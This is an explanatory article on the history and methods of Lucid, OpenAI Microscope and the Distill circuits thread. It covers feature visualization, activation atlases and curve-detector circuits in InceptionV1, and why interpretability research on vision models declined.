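# Lucid, OpenAI Microscope and the decline of circuits research on vision models

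## What were Lucid, OpenAI Microscope and the circuits thread?

Lucid, OpenAI Microscope and the circuits thread were three projects for studying how image-recognition neural networks work internally. Lucid, which Google researchers released in March 2018, was a code library for making pictures of what the parts of a network respond to. The circuits thread, a series of short articles that began in the online journal Distill in March 2020, tried to explain one such network piece by piece. Microscope, which followed in April 2020, was a website where the AI company OpenAI published ready-made pictures for several well-known networks. Largely the same few people made all three, first at Google and then at OpenAI, and anyone could use them for free. By 2021 the central figure, Chris Olah, had left to help found another AI company, Anthropic, and had turned to language models. Lucid's owners later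 archived the library, and this style of research on image networks became less common. Researchers have offered several explanations for the decline, not all of them compatible.

### Neural networks in brief

Programmers choose a neural network's general layout, and an automatic training process then adjusts a very large set of numbers inside it until it does its task well. The basic unit is the neuron, which takes in many numbers and outputs one. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer before. In an image network, the first layer receives the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and the last gives a probability for each label the network can assign, such as "snorkel" or "frying pan".

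Every connection between two neurons has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and puts out zero if the sum is negative:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that training also sets. The result is the neuron's activation, and researchers say a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training usually changes the weights but not the pattern of connections, as Olah pointed out to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast.

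Most of these image networks are convolutional, meaning they run the same detectors at every position of the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's activity as a cube, with two sides for position in the image and the third for the detectors, or channels. It uses "neuron" for a single cell of the cube. The later articles mostly use the word for a whole channel. In that sense, one neuron produces hundreds of activations for a single image, one for each overlapping patch (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*).

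The group studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, more than any other network. It sorts images into 1,000 categories and won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in labelling photographs. It has around 10,000 distinct neurons, in the later sense of the word, few enough that a team could hope to go through them all.

Two other kinds of network matter to the later history. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, typically to predict the next word or part of a word. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with the architecture used for language models.

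### Features and circuits

Most of the vocabulary of this research comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening article of the circuits thread. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which means a number computed from the image that rises or falls with what the image contains. It proposed that a network's features correspond to directions in a layer. A direction is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron. A feature counts as meaningful if it tracks a property that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

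A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1, the 447th in the layer "mixed4c", fires at cars. Its incoming weights make it respond more strongly to wheels at the bottom of the image patch it covers and windows at the top. Someone who knows what the wheel, window and car neurons respond to can therefore read from the weights the rule that windows above wheels make a car.

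Olah told Wiblin that researchers often inspected the weights of a network's first layer but almost never those of any other, because only there did they know what the inputs were, namely colours. In deeper layers, a weight is a number connecting two neurons whose meanings are unknown. He compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions, which make no sense until the reader knows what the variables hold. Researchers therefore needed a way to find out what thousands of neurons respond to before they could start on the weights, and Lucid and Microscope provided one.

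*Zoom In* made three claims, all of which it labelled speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect these features into circuits that people can study and understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper had only anecdotal evidence for the last claim, universality, from a couple of simple features that appeared in several image networks. If universality held, findings about InceptionV1 would carry over to other models and could build up into something like a periodic table of visual features. If it was mostly false, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

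Work that tries to recover a network's algorithm from its neurons and weights now usually goes by the name of mechanistic interpretability.

### Who built them, and why

Lucid descended from DeepDream, code that Google researchers published in 2015 and that became popular for its psychedelic images. In 2017 Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert showed in Distill that the same technique could reveal what individual neurons detect. In this method, which they called feature visualization, a program adjusts an image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. When Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* for Google, they said the earlier work had not explained how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. The new article attached a picture to every neuron, so that instead of learning that "neuron 538 fired a little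 bit", a reader could see that a floppy-ear detector had fired and how much this raised the probability of "Labrador retriever".

Google released Lucid together with the article on 6 March 2018. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the code repository as created on 25 January. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote most of the library. It ran on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and came with notebooks, which are documents that mix text with runnable code. Readers could use them to reproduce the article's pictures in a browser without installing anything. In the accompanying notes, the developers called Lucid research code, said it was not an official Google product, and warned that its volunteer maintainers could not give much technical support.

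At least two of Lucid's three main authors soon moved to another company and helped to maintain the code from there, but it stayed in the TensorFlow project's account. When activation atlases (maps of the combinations of neurons that fire across a million images) came out in March 2019, OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* listed Olah and Schubert as OpenAI authors and Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson as co-authors at Google. In Google's announcement of the same work, Carter (2019) pointed readers to notebooks that built on Lucid. A year later Carter was also at OpenAI.

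At OpenAI the group, called Clarity, studied how neurons connect. Olah had begun explaining neurons by their weights in 2018 and had built some tools for it. Gabriel Goh extended the work, and Nick Cammarata then traced much larger circuits and studied curve-detecting neurons. *Zoom In*, by these three and Schubert, Carter and Michael Petrov, appeared on 10 March 2020. It opened the circuits thread in Distill, a journal that Olah had co-founded and that placed great value on clear explanation.

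A "thread" was an experimental publishing format. A single circuit or small family of features suits a short article better than a normal machine-learning paper, so Distill invited short articles, added comments from experts in neighbouring fields, and ran an open chat channel where newcomers could ask for a small project. The circuits thread grew to nine articles.

OpenAI released Microscope a month after *Zoom In*. Schubert, Petrov and Carter did most of the work, with contributions from Cammarata, Goh and Olah. The site covered every significant layer and neuron of eight or nine image networks (both numbers appear in OpenAI's announcement), including InceptionV1 and AlexNet, which won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. Visitors could see, for each neuron, images generated by Lucid and, as InfoQ (2020) described, real photographs that made the neuron fire strongly. They could also see plots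 of its response to artificial test patterns, a technique that Synced (2020) traced to neuroscience.

OpenAI called these networks "model organisms", after the few species that biologists study in depth so that their findings build on one another, and gave three reasons for building the site. First, looking up a neuron would take seconds, whereas making its picture with Lucid took minutes. The group credited this speed with helping it notice features it had not expected. Second, every neuron would have its own web address. If one researcher claimed that 4c:447 detects cars by combining the wheel detector 4b:373 and the window detector 4b:237, anyone else could follow three links and check the claim. Third, the site would prevent confusion about which network was meant, a real risk when five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation.

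The remaining reason was computing time. Interpretability needs little computing power by the standards of AI research, but picturing every neuron of a network can still take hundreds of hours on a GPU, the type of chip used for such calculations. OpenAI would do this work once for everybody. Olah considered this a deeper advantage of the whole subject. Biologists each study a different individual animal, but researchers of neural networks can all examine exactly the same network, so one organisation can prepare a reference to it for all of them. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said on the site that the main value was in "persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing models over the long term. That persistence was vulnerable because a link to a neuron works only as long as someone keeps the page online, whereas a software library can survive in the copies that its users make.

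### The puzzle

The projects were popular. By January 2025, 4,683 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred (roughly, bookmarked) Lucid. In 2020, a post on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, praised *Zoom In* for concrete, testable claims that others might build a field on. Readers there also had reservations, and one feared that researchers would learn to tell good stories about 95% of a network's weights while missing something important in the rest.

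Good instruments are often credited with creating fields of research. *Zoom In* begins with the examples of the microscope, which led to cell biology, and X-ray crystallography, which made the structure of DNA visible. *Predictable serendipity*, a study of more than 750 major discoveries, connects breakthroughs usually attributed to luck with the arrival of new tools, and *Redefining the scientific method* reports that every major discovery it examined required sophisticated methods or instruments. Because both studies start from successes, they can show that discoveries need tools, but not how often a good tool appears and little comes of it. Olah and colleagues gave one such example, writing that microscopes languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one.

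Researchers had tools for studying image networks early on. Lucid was available in 2018 and Microscope in 2020. Both were free and could be used from a browser, and researchers had a journal in which to publish their findings. Mechanistic interpretability later flourished, but mainly on language models, for which researchers had to build new tools.

Circuits research on vision models may have declined partly because it lacked usable tools. In *Prisma*, which describes a newer toolkit for vision transformers, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) attributed vision research's lag behind language research partly to limited access to tools, trained weights and standard code. Or the tools may have decayed because their makers had left. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, recalled that he and Olah decided to apply interpretability to language when they left OpenAI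 to start the company. The rise of language models could also explain both the research decline and the decay of the tools, if it drew away researchers and maintainers alike. The method may also have reached its own limits, since many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues already called this a major challenge in 2020. Finally, the decline may be partly an illusion, and the work may have continued with other methods and other networks. Joseph and colleagues also wrote that mechanistic interpretability for vision models had recently been "gaining traction".

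## How did Lucid and Microscope show what a neuron responds to?

Lucid and Microscope both relied on feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image while the network's weights stay the same. Training does the reverse, adjusting the weights and leaving the images unchanged. Feature visualization works because the program can calculate, for every pixel, how fast a neuron's activation would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Together, these rates are called the gradient.

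### From noise to a picture

The researcher chooses an objective, a number for the program to maximize, such as the activation of one neuron. The program fills an image with random noise, passes it through the network and computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the image. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the objective and repeats the calculation on the new image, usually several hundred times.

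A made-up neuron with two pixels as its only inputs and weights of 3 and −1 is enough to follow the arithmetic:

activation = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂)

Each pixel can range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If both start at middle grey, (0.5, 0.5), the activation is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The gradient is (3, −1), so the activation rises if the first pixel gets brighter or the second gets darker, and the first pixel has three times the effect. With a step size of 0.1, the program adds 0.3 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The image is now (0.8, 0.4) and the activation is 2.0. The next step would take the first pixel to 1.1, so the program stops it at 1, which gives (1, 0.3) and an activation of 2.7. After that, only the second pixel can change, and the activation rises by 0.1 per step to its maximum of 3. The finished picture is a white pixel next to a black one.

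Anyone could have read that answer straight from the two weights, but this isn't possible for a neuron deep inside InceptionV1, which depends on the pixels through many layers and whose gradient changes whenever the image does. The objective also has many peaks, and the random noise at the start affects which one the program reaches. In Lucid's notebooks, three runs with default settings for the same neuron (number 476 in the layer "mixed4a") ended with objectives of 1,151, 1,235 and 1,281, and produced different pictures.

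A simpler way to find out what a neuron responds to is to search a large collection of photographs for those that make it fire. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation has the advantage of separating what makes a neuron fire from what merely tends to appear in the same photographs. A neuron that fires at pictures of dogs on lawns might be detecting the dog or the grass. If the program builds an image from noise and fur appears, the fur is there because it raised the activation. Optimisation is also more flexible, since a researcher can use it to see how an image would have to change for a second neuron to fire too. However, it generally produces one extreme example, whereas a search through photographs also finds images that make the neuron fire moderately.

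### What the program can maximise

*Feature Visualization* lists several objectives for different purposes. In the table, x and y stand for the position in the image and z for the detector. Here, as in Lucid's code, "neuron" has the narrow sense of one detector at one position.

| Objective | Number to maximise | Resulting picture |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer[x, y, z], one detector at one position | One copy of the pattern |
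| Channel | layer[:, :, z], one detector at every position | The pattern repeated across the image |
| Layer | layer[:, :, :]², the squared activations of all detectors | A DeepDream image of whatever the layer responds to |
| Direction | h · v, a weighted combination of detectors | What the combination responds to |
| Class | The network's score for one label | The network's version of, say, a snorkel |

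Most of the published pictures used the channel objective. The class objective needs some care, because a network converts its scores s into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of label k = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The program can therefore raise the probability of "snorkel" by lowering the scores of the other 999 labels, without making the image look any more like a snorkel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures by maximising a label's score instead of its probability. They were not certain that the other labels' scores explained the difference, and suggested that softmax might just be hard to optimise through.

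A similar problem arises when a neuron's weighted sum is negative. The neuron outputs zero, and any small change to the image leaves it at zero, so the gradient is also zero and the program can't use it to decide how to change the image. Lucid's notebooks avoid this by maximising the sum before the max(0, …) step, which is usually called ReLU. This is why layer names in the code end in "pre_relu".

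Researchers could also write their own objectives. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), for example, used Lucid to visualise whole clusters of neurons by maximising the combined size of the neurons' inputs.

### Why the simplest version produces noise

The method as described so far fails on a real network. The activation rises as it should, but the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns. If the program runs for long enough, the image usually shows something of what the neuron detects, but the noise dominates, and choosing the step size carefully does not remove it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared the result to an optical illusion for neural networks and thought the patterns were closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to give the wrong answer.

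They did not fully understand what caused the patterns, but part of it seemed to be how convolutional networks shrink an image from layer to layer. Some layers move their detectors two or more pixels at a time, and others, called pooling layers, summarise each small block of values as one. As a result, some pixels influence the output more than the pixels beside them. This gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, and every step adds a little of it to the image.

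The program needs some constraint that favours natural-looking images, and researchers had tried many. The mildest penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image after each step, which suppresses noise but also real edges. At the other extreme, a second network trained on photographs keeps the image realistic. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but a viewer can no longer tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the second one. A very strong constraint of this kind amounts to searching through photographs again, which makes it hard to distinguish what causes the neuron to respond from what merely appears alongside it.

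### Random transformations

Lucid used two milder remedies together. The first is to move, resize and rotate the image slightly at random before every step, so that the program can only make progress with patterns that survive these changes. Written as a formula, the program looks for

max over θ of E[ a( t( I(θ) ) ) ]

where θ is the set of numbers that the program adjusts, I(θ) is the image they describe, t is a random transformation, a is the activation or other objective, and E is the average over all the transformations that might come up. The program does not compute this average. At each step it draws one transformation and follows the gradient for that one:

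θ ← θ + η ∇a( t( I(θ) ) )

Here η is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Over many steps, the effects of the individual transformations average out.

Suppose the program swaps the two-pixel neuron's pixels half the time, which is the smallest possible version of a random shift. The old best picture, (1, 0), now scores 3 half the time and 0 the other half, or 1.5 on average. Two white pixels score 2 either way, so they become the best picture. The shift has removed a pattern that depended on exact pixel positions, even though the neuron does respond most to white beside black. Shifts usually affect real features less, because an eye or a wheel covers many pixels and looks much the same when moved by a few.

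Lucid's tutorial shows roughly how much of the activation depends on such fragile detail. With all transformations switched off, the objective for neuron 476 reached 2,420 after 512 steps. With random shifts of up to two pixels it reached 1,853, and with a wide range of shifts, rotations and changes of size it reached only 1,196. These are single runs, but the differences are far larger than those between the three default runs. The noisiest picture, made without transformations, scored about twice as high as the most constrained one, so a high activation is a poor guide to a picture's quality.

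### Changing the coordinates of the image

The second remedy keeps the same objective but changes the numbers that describe the image. Lucid uses a Fourier representation, which stores the strengths of a set of waves instead of a brightness for every pixel. The waves are stripes of different widths and directions that add up to the image. Wide waves make up the large light and dark areas, and narrow ones make up the fine detail. Lucid scales the waves so that the program changes the narrow ones, which contain the noise, more slowly. The red, green and blue values in photographs also tend to rise and fall together, so the developers measured this correlation in the training images and chose colour coordinates that remove it.

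With two pixels, a wide wave corresponds to their average, m, and a narrow wave to the amount d by which each differs from that average. Then x₁ = m + d, x₂ = m − d, and the activation is 2m + 4d. To slow down the fine detail, the program can store e = 4d in place of d, so the activation becomes 2m + e and its gradient in m and e is (2, 1). A step of 0.1 now raises m by 0.2 and e by 0.1, so d rises by only 0.025. The image moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.725, 0.675), where in the original coordinates it moved to (0.8, 0.4). The program now brightens both pixels first and separates them later, although the best picture is still (1, 0).

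The route affects the outcome because a real network has many peaks. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that a change of coordinates alters how large an area of starting points leads to each peak. The program therefore becomes more likely to reach some pictures and less likely to reach others, even though the objective is the same. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that the new coordinates produced better pictures sooner, but could not tell whether they only sped up the search or also steered it away from noise. In Lucid's tutorial, another neuron in the same layer reached 809 after 512 steps in ordinary pixel coordinates and 1,191 in the new ones. The new coordinates raised the score by making the climb easier, unlike the transformations, which had lowered it by ruling out fragile patterns.

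### Several pictures of one neuron

One picture may show only part of what a neuron responds to. To get a varied set, the program can optimise several images at once and subtract a penalty for similarity. For each image it computes a table G, whose entry for detectors i and j records how strongly the two fire in the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j], summed over all positions x, y

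It then compares the tables of every pair of images a and b, treating each table as one long list of numbers:

similarity = Σ (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖), summed over all pairs with a ≠ b

The idea comes from style transfer, which repaints a photograph in an artist's style and uses the same tables to make two images alike. One of Lucid's notebooks applies the penalty, multiplied by 100, to four images for a neuron in the layer "mixed5a". According to *Feature Visualization*, this neuron responds to various kinds of ball.

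Varied pictures can also correct a mistaken reading. The single picture for neuron 143 in "mixed4a" contained two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that the neuron mostly responded to the texture of fur. The photographs that made it fire were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, the penalty that makes the pictures differ can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, or divide a feature in unnatural ways. Someone studying the ball neuron might want footballs in one picture and golf balls in another, but the penalty does not guarantee that.

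### Lucid's design

Lucid put each of these choices in a separate part of the library, so that a researcher could change one and leave the rest alone. Objectives state what to maximise. Parameterisations state which numbers describe the image, and transforms state how to disturb it at each step. A fourth part, the model zoo, supplies trained networks in a common format. A complete program takes only a few lines:

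```python
import lucid.modelzoo.vision_models as models
import lucid.optvis.render as render

model = models.InceptionV1()
model.load_graphdef()
render.render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")
```

The first two lines load parts of the library, the next two load the network, and the last makes the picture. The text in quotation marks names the layer and the neuron.

By default, Lucid produced an image 128 pixels wide and high in 512 steps, using the wave and colour coordinates. Its standard transforms added a border and shifted, resized and rotated the image. The pictures in the 2017 article came from longer runs of 2,560 steps, which gave stronger colours. These runs shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They used Adam, a common optimisation method that adapts the step for each number separately,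 with a learning rate, or basic step size, of 0.05.

Researchers still choose the number of steps by judgement. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which questions how reliable such pictures are, used 512 steps for some images in its opening figure and 6 or 32 for others, depending on what looked best. It noted that there was no principled way to choose. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applied the method to diffusion models, a type of image generator, and settled on 100 steps. At learning rates of 0.05 and above, runs of 1,000 to 2,000 steps brought back the fine-grained noise.

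Because Lucid's objectives were ordinary code, researchers could add them together. The tutorial combines the objectives for neurons 476 and 465 to produce one image that activates both. The combined objective reached 2,312, about four-fifths of what the two neurons had reached in separate images. Gradually shifting weight from one neuron to the other produces a series of images that blends from the first feature to the second. The frames do not normally line up, so an eye may jump from one corner to another. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* solved this by building each frame from two layers of numbers, one unique to that frame and one shared by all the frames.

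The same article extended the method to 3D textures and transparent images. If the numbers being optimized describe the surface of a 3D model, the program can render the model from a new random angle at each step, producing a texture that activates the neuron from every side. If the image can be transparent and the objective rewards transparency, the parts that have little effect on the neuron fade out. This addressed a weakness of the method, since an ordinary picture doesn't show which parts the neuron depends on. Artists also used these techniques.

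By version 0.3, Lucid's model zoo gave access to 27 vision models through the same commands. Lucid ran on the first version of TensorFlow, which later became a problem. Lucent, a version of the library for the rival software PyTorch, uses the same objectives, parameterisations and transforms structure and also runs 512 steps by default. The method needs only a gradient, so it isn't limited to convolutional networks. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) also used it on vision transformers in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*.

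### Activation atlases

A picture of a single neuron can give a false impression of how a network works, because neurons rarely fire alone. A layer with hundreds of neurons has far too many combinations to picture them all, so *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* used only combinations that real photographs produce. The program ran a million images through InceptionV1 and, for each one, recorded the activations of a whole layer at one random position as a list of up to several hundred numbers. An algorithm called UMAP arranged the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The program then laid a grid over the map, averaged the lists in each cell and made a picture for each average.

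The objective for these pictures differed slightly from the usual one for a direction:

objective = (h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

Here v is the average list and h is the list that the current image produces. The cosine is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and smaller otherwise, so a larger n puts more weight on matching the mixture of neurons and less on making them fire strongly. Each cell also had the label that its activations most supported.

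On the map of a middle layer, animal heads gradually give way to fur, then legs, then bare ground, beaches and open water. An atlas can also reveal unexpected associations in a network. An atlas of woks and frying pans showed that the presence of noodles counted in favour of "wok", and OpenAI reported that adding noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan made the network misclassify it 45% of the time. But an atlas shows only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs, so it cannot show how a network would react to very different images.

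### What Microscope added

Lucid made pictures on request, whereas Microscope stored pictures made in advance. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* was already a clickable catalogue of the neurons in nine layers of InceptionV1, and Microscope covered more networks and used more techniques. According to VentureBeat, Microscope held millions of images. OpenAI released them under a Creative Commons licence, so others could reuse them. At one to two minutes per picture, making one for each of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 alone would take a single GPU about 170 to 330 hours, which fits OpenAI's estimate of the computing time saved.

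Visitors to Microscope chose a place in the network and then a technique for looking at it. InfoQ traced the site's name to the comparison with choosing a slide and a lens. Each network appeared as a diagram of connected layers, with hundreds of neurons in each layer. The site offered generated pictures, photographs (called dataset examples), plots for artificial patterns (synthetic tuning curves) and, as Synced reported, DeepDream images.

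The techniques make up for each other's weaknesses. Olah and colleagues thought feature visualization and dataset examples made a strong argument together. Feature visualization shows that a pattern causes the neuron to fire, while the dataset examples test whether the neuron responds to that pattern in real images and whether it also responds to something else. Before Microscope, a researcher who wanted both had to run Lucid and search the training images.

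The links made some claims easier to check than others. Someone who doubted OpenAI's example of the car detector could open the three pages and see whether the generated pictures and the photographs showed cars, wheels and windows. That would test what the neurons respond to, but not whether the car neuron is built from the other two, because none of the four techniques displays the weights between neurons. Checking that would require inspecting the network itself. A separate tool called the Weight Explorer later let people browse InceptionV1's weights, though *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, describes it as "somewhat janky".

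## What did researchers find with these tools?

Olah (2020) reported in the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (convolutional neural networks) that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and had covered about 80% of the early layers. The team took longer to work out the weights between neurons, and did so in detail for only a few small parts of the network.

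### Three claims and the evidence for them

*Zoom In* made three claims, about features, the circuits that connect them, and universality across networks. Olah and colleagues modelled these on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also turn out to be wrong.

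"Zoom In" supported its claim about features with three examples from InceptionV1: curve detectors, detectors for a change from fine to coarse detail, and a dog-head detector. For its claim about circuits, it showed how the network builds curve, dog-head and car detectors from neurons in earlier layers. Its evidence for universality was only anecdotal.

Many researchers doubted even the claim about features. Some thought that image networks respond mainly to texture, or to patterns too faint for people to see, and that seemingly meaningful neurons had misled earlier observers. For example, the photographs that make neuron 4b:409 fire contain dogs' heads, but the neuron could be detecting snouts, or a fur texture that occurs only on heads. Olah answered with a generated picture in which a snout, eyes and fur appeared together, arranged roughly as on a head. Thousands of hours of such inspection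 convinced his group that most neurons, or in some cases combinations of neurons, are understandable. Sceptics had little reason to take this on trust, so the group tested one family of neurons as thoroughly as it could.

The group chose to study curve detectors. Researchers agreed that networks contain edge detectors but disagreed about whether they contain detectors for ears or cars, and curves lie somewhere in between. Artificial curves are also easy to draw, which allows systematic tests. The neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, so the group could trace every connection back to the input.

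### Ten neurons that respond to curves

InceptionV1's layer mixed3b (3b) contains ten curve detectors. Each responds to arcs at its own angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues listed seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Three rely on the weights, and the other four concern only what makes the neurons fire. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) set out those four in *Curve Detectors*, mostly for one neuron, 3b:379.

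Pictures generated to excite the neuron always showed curves, even with the penalty that makes the pictures differ from one another, so another pattern is unlikely to excite it as strongly. But the pictures reveal little about weak activations, and most activations are weak. Before the ReLU step, the neuron's average value is about −200, so it fires in 11% of cases, and stronger activations become exponentially rarer. The group therefore sampled photographs from the whole range of activations. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the generated picture, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images with no arcs, and the most negative values came from curves rotated by more than 45 degrees.

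Many of the photographs that most excited neuron 3b:379 showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the group calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to 3b:379's input by multiplying that neuron's activation by its weight to 3b:379. It then used feature visualization to turn the contributions into pictures, which showed curves.

Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. His labels matched the activations well when the neuron fired strongly. But strong firing is so rare that most of the images with curves fell in the range where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. The group argued that a count of images is the wrong measure, because a neuron that barely fires has little effect on the rest of the network. It weighted each activation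 level by its size instead:

share due to curves = Σ a · p(a) · c(a) / Σ a · p(a)

Here a is an activation level, p(a) is how often it occurs, and c(a) is the fraction of images at that level that contain a curve. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 for each of 99 images without curves and at 500 for one image with a curve. The curve image is 1% of the images but accounts for about 34% of the total activation (500/1,490). For neuron 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total activation.

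*Curve Detectors* attributes the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Some evidence supports this. Cammarata began to see afterimages after staring at hundreds of curves, and the contribution pictures revealed faint curves in many images that he had not labelled as curves. However, those pictures show the network's own earlier features, many of which are lines and curves, so they are weaker evidence than a second person's labels would have been.

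Simple drawn curves raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neuron tolerated changes in radius, colour and brightness. It responded somewhat to corners, and more strongly as the group rounded them into arcs. But barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift its activation by several standard deviations. The group saw the same fragility in edge detectors as early as the second layer.

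As the group rotated photographs of curves, one detector gradually stopped firing and the next started. *Zoom In* concluded that the family covers all 360 degrees, but the later article's plots show two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons that respond to curves at two different angles help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more curve detectors in the gaps using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a larger set of features.

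*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) questions whether separate detectors are the right description. It found a single multi-dimensional feature that stays active for curves at every angle and represents the angle as a position on a loop. On this view, the ten neurons are fragments of one continuous representation. They still respond to curves, but the loop doesn't fit Olah and colleagues' definition of a feature as a single direction, because it needs at least two directions.

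### How the network builds a curve detector

Once the group knew what the neurons in neighbouring layers responded to, it could interpret the weights between them. The first layers contain Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle. Later layers combine these into rough line detectors, then into better line detectors and early curve detectors, and finally into the curve detectors in layer 3b. At each stage, a detector has positive weights from earlier detectors that match the direction of its curve at each point.

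A made-up detector for an arch, ∩, shows why this works. An arch rises on the left, is flat in the middle and falls on the right. Suppose the previous layer detects rising, flat and falling lines at each of these three places, with an activation of 1 if the line is there and 0 if not:

activation = max(0, rising_left + flat_middle + falling_right − falling_left − rising_right)

An arch gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A horizontal line matches only the flat piece in the middle, so it gives 1. A bowl, ∪, gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which becomes 0. The real neurons also respond partially to straight edges at the right angle, and their sums are strongly negative for curves that face the wrong way.

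In InceptionV1, a 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. If the two have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. If they have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The early detectors also fire weakly at curves turned by 180 degrees, which the group called echoes. The negative weights may explain why the later detectors, in layer 3b, do not.

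These grids simplify the network slightly. InceptionV1 first compresses the previous layer into a smaller number of channels and then applies the 5-by-5 detectors. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together, which ignores a ReLU between them. They also set aside many small connections whose role they did not understand.

Researchers also could not explain why curve detectors respond a little to short lines that stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. *Curve Detectors* considers several explanations, including the spokes of wheels, a use in detecting fur, and a side effect of how the circuit suppresses repeating textures, but does not favour any of them. The same effect occurs in other networks, and possibly in a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex.

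### A copy written by hand

The strongest test of the group's understanding was to rewrite the circuit without training. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, according to Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the thread in the Alignment Newsletter. Much of it consists of rotated copies, so he estimates that only the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters needs to be explained.

Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network. The program covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, from the first edge detectors up to the curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then compared the resulting network with InceptionV1. When they showed both networks drawn curves with a range of radii and angles, the neurons in Olah's network responded approximately as those in InceptionV1 did.

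*Zoom In* says the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the originals, and *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical paper about explaining AI systems, also calls the resemblance close, but neither quantifies it. Shah noted in the newsletter that the copy, unlike the original, was not robust to colours and textures. Neel Nanda, in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, says the group also substituted the artificial neurons into the circuit and compared performance. He calls the work "a gold standard" for interpretability.

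The copy shows that the algorithm the group described is enough to detect drawn curves. The test was demanding because no training could correct a mistaken weight. It can't rule out that InceptionV1 also uses those neurons for other things, and the copy's lack of robustness suggests that the description left out some of what the original circuit does.

### High-low frequency detectors

The group was more surprised by fifteen neurons in the layer before, mixed3a, than by curve detectors, which a person might expect to find in an image network. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes these neurons, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other. Their name comes from image processing, where fine detail is called high frequency and smooth areas are called low frequency. They often fire at a sharp foreground against a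 blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head or the lattice of a microphone. They also respond to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen.

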